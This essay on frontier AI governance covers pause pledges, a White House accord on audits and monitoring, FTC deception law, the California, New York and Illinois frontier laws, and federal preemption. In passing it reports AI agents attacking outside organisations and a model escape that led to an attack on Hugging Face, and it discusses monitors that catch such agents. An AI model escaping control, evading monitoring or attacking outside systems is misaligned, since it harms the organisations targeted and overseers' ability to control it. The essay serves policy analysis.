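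A developer can also change a promise before having to keep it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it replaced that policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would determine how fast the technology advances. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and safety plans.

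The argument against the change is that a promise to pause matters only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and those reasons are strongest when rivals are close behind. The old pledge was also easier for outsiders to check, because Anthropic itself now judges whether its lead is significant. OpenAI voluntarily paused training later in the year after its agents attacked outside organisations, though it also decided for itself when to resume. The title of the newsletter Transformer's article on Anthropic's change, *The end of voluntary pauses*, was therefore too strong.

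### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control and audit. If a developer uses a monitor to catch AI agents that try to enter outside computer systems, the monitor belongs to the first layer, the company's internal controls. In the second layer, an internal team checks that the monitor works and that staff fix the problems it finds. In the third, an external auditor tests the whole arrangement. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board reads both sets of reports and makes sure managers act on them.

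The accord's structure is sensible, and the board committee could help when managers want to release a model that the auditor has doubts about. However, the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do then. It names no auditor and sets no standards for an auditor's qualifications, independence or methods. The companies can keep the audit reports secret. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", contains no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it.

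The accord also covers only its six signatories, which do not include Amazon or Microsoft, although both signed the EU code. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, likes the accord's flexibility but asks what would happen if a new frontier developer ignored it. Courts might eventually treat the accord as the industry's standard of care, but only after someone sues.

The administration met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. The deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but a company could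 meet the first deadline by hiring a lenient auditor and giving it little to examine.

### When a broken promise is deception

The Cato Institute notes that publishing the commitments could allow the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to punish companies that break them. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, which can include misleading customers about safety. The FTC generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions.

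The FTC would have its strongest case against a developer that told customers an outside auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had seen them. A case against a developer whose controls were merely weak would be harder, because the accord promises "robust" controls without defining the word. A developer that openly withdrew from the accord would probably deceive nobody, so the FTC could not use this law to make a company keep its promises forever.

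The requirement that the claim matter to consumers is also a poor fit for catastrophic risk. A person choosing a chatbot for homework may not care how its developer tests whether it could help someone make biological weapons, although the public has a strong interest in that testing. Business customers might care more, particularly about agents that could damage their own systems.

Punishment can also be slow. The FTC usually has to obtain an order against a company, and the company has to violate it, before the agency can seek large civil penalties. In 2011, Facebook settled FTC charges over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

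The Cato Institute has the opposite worry, that the accord gives the government too much discretion. The accord leaves open which agency decides whether controls are robust, whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution, and which sanctions officials may use. An administration could therefore pressure a developer it disliked without having to show that the developer had broken a specific rule. A statute with defined duties and penalties would protect developers better.

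### Three state mandates

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as a stricter version of SB 53. New York and Illinois then passed laws so similar to California's that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as a de facto national standard.

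| | White House accord | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Signed September 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Who has the main duties | Six signatories | Frontier developers with revenue above $500m | Frontier developers with revenue above $500m | Frontier developers with revenue above $500m |
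| Written safety framework | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | None | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Yes, with no set standard | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company above the revenue threshold must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or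 serious crime with little human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

Among other things, the framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use.

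The most important provision makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. For example, if a developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model and then releases one without that test, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. The attorney general doesn't have to show that any consumer was misled. A separate provision prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

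This gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can be fined for skipping outside testing that it committed to, but the risk is much lower if it only said it would "consider" it. A company can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A law like this would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping a promise to pause, but it would have required an explanation.

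The duty to report incidents is also narrow. The escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so it would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Regulators could therefore fail to learn of many near misses that would help them find weak safeguards.

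New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after agreeing with legislators to change it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version drops the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts and lowers the fines. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* puts the fines at $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations.

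Accounts differ on who will enforce the law. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reported in January that the attorney general would enforce it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amendments signed in March give the state's financial regulator broad powers to enforce the law and write rules under it. The rule-making power may matter more than the fines, because it could let the regulator make the duties more specific without waiting for the legislature.

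Illinois went furthest of the three states. Its annual audit has no equivalent in the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety and may see unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The White House accord does not settle any of these matters.

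From 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois, and must share the state's costs of running the system. This only slightly resembles a licence, because the state doesn't assess whether the developer is safe and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

### Rules about management, with small fines

All three laws are mainly management-based, with a few prescriptive details such as reporting deadlines. None sets a maximum level of risk or requires a particular safety test result. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion determine which dangers the framework must cover, but not how unlikely the developer has to make them.

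Under the EU code, developers should proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable, whereas the state laws require them to describe how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The Illinois auditor will check whether a developer complied with the law and its own framework, so a developer with a lax framework could pass by following it carefully. Responsible Care's audits had the same weakness.

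The fines are also very small for the largest developers. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million in less than half an hour. Under the EU's AI Act, a company of that size could be fined hundreds of times as much. If a rival were about to release a competing model, and completing a promised test would cost a developer $50 million in lost sales, the fine alone would not persuade it to wait. The NRC can halt a reactor, but none of the state laws explicitly lets officials halt a model's training or release. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic information and report incidents, but the main penalty clauses in California and Illinois name only large developers.

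The laws probably depend more on information than on fines. In California and Illinois, if an employee who manages these risks reports a serious danger or a violation to the authorities, the developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company and tell them each month what it has done about their report. This could help with the problem at Boeing, where employees distrusted the company's reporting system. In California, if an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

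Nobody can yet say whether these laws have made developers operate more safely. Only California's was in force during 2026, and most of the developers it covers had published safety frameworks before it required them.

### Why a developer might want a mandate

OpenAI has said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, and the accord itself suggests it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Some critics suspect a hidden motive because companies rarely ask for restrictions on themselves, but Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a company could genuinely benefit from a rule that binds it.

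In the model, a creator builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either or both. The two bargain over how to share the revenue. The creator then invests in safety, and the specialist decides how much to add. If either walks away, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the product's final safety, while each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost equals the square of the safety it adds.

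| Minimum safety required | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8, for the specialist's product only | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 2 for the creator and 4 for the specialist's product | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With no rule, each company adds one unit of safety, because it pays the full cost of any extra safety but gets only half of the extra revenue. Both would earn more if each added two units. But if the creator did so alone, the specialist would still add only one, and the creator's profit would fall from 3 to 2. A rule that binds both companies solves this problem by acting as a commitment device, a way for each to guarantee that it will add two units.

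The second row shows how a weak rule can make the product less safe than it was without any regulation. The creator knows that the specialist must reach 1.8 whatever happens, so it stops investing in safety. The specialist then does all the safety work and barely makes a profit. Laufer and colleagues find that a weak rule can have this effect under a wide range of conditions, provided that without the rule the creator would have invested something in safety and the specialist would have made a profit.

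The result relies on the strong assumptions that the regulator can measure safety and that penalties are strict enough to make everybody comply. The model also assumes that safer products earn more, although a fuller version lets the companies invest in performance too. It assumes that harm to bystanders doesn't affect anyone's profit. The model has only one creator, so it doesn't cover a race between developers.

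The state laws don't match either regulated case in the table. They apply to creators, so the model gives no reason to expect them to backfire in this way. The warning would better fit a law that regulated only the hospitals and banks that use AI. But the state laws set no minimum level of safety, so the model can't be used to show that they will produce the benefits in the last row.

A similar argument applies to rival developers, though it needs a different model. Two companies might both prefer to test for another month, but each may fear that the other will release first and take its customers. A mandate that made both wait would relieve that fear. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge and OpenAI's complaint about the cost of pausing both fit this explanation. The mandate would help only if it required something costly that the companies would not do anyway and covered every serious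 rival, including foreign ones.

Developers may also support a mandate because it comes with legal protection. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would free developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they met conditions that include publishing a safety protocol. A developer that already publishes one would gain a lot of protection for little extra work. A company's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that the regulation is strict.

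### Whether mandates protect the largest companies

Another objection is that mandates protect the companies that already lead the industry. Writing a framework and preparing for an audit cost roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.05% for one earning $20 billion. Leading companies might accept this cost if it slowed their challengers.

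Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued at a December 2026 debate that inconsistent state rules are particularly expensive for smaller businesses. He warned that some might withdraw from states where complying became too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

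The objection is fairly weak against the three frontier laws. Their heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue, and they do not cover start-ups that build products on someone else's model. The laws are also similar enough that a developer can write one framework for all three states. The objection would be stronger if developers needed a licence before training, or if there were so few qualified auditors that the largest companies hired them all.

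A new laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very capable model before it sold anything. Because of the revenue threshold, these laws would not require it to have a framework unless affiliated companies' revenue took it over the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed trigger, based on research spending, would probably cover it. California has at least told its technology department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027.

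Voluntary arrangements can favour incumbents too. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the Cato Institute points out that smaller companies are not included. If courts later treated those standards as the measure of reasonable care, six large companies would in effect have written rules for their future competitors, without the public votes a legislature has to hold.

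### Congress and the states

Federal law could replace all three state mandates. Industry and the Trump administration have tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

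The administration has opposed individual bills as well. In early 2026, Utah legislators considered a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House called it "unfixable" in February, and it later died in the state senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The bill would have mandated practices quite close to those the administration later praised companies for promising.

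Executive pressure can discourage states from regulating AI, but it is disputed whether it can override their laws. In July the FTC argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules implicitly displace some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

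Congress has clearer authority. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, the leading developers would have faced audits twice a year. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (*Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

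Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The duties would depend on a developer's size. The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws.

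The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is now reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, and may proceed without Obernolte. If the final federal law allowed 15 days to report an incident, for example, Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline. Her version would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

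A federal minimum of this kind would extend the mandate to every state and let states experiment with stricter rules. But it would give developers less of the uniformity Schruers wants, and somebody would have to decide which of two rules was stricter. A state might require more frequent audits, for example, while the federal law required more thorough ones.

Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House but four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate. Democrats are also well short of the two-thirds majorities needed in both houses to override a veto by Trump.
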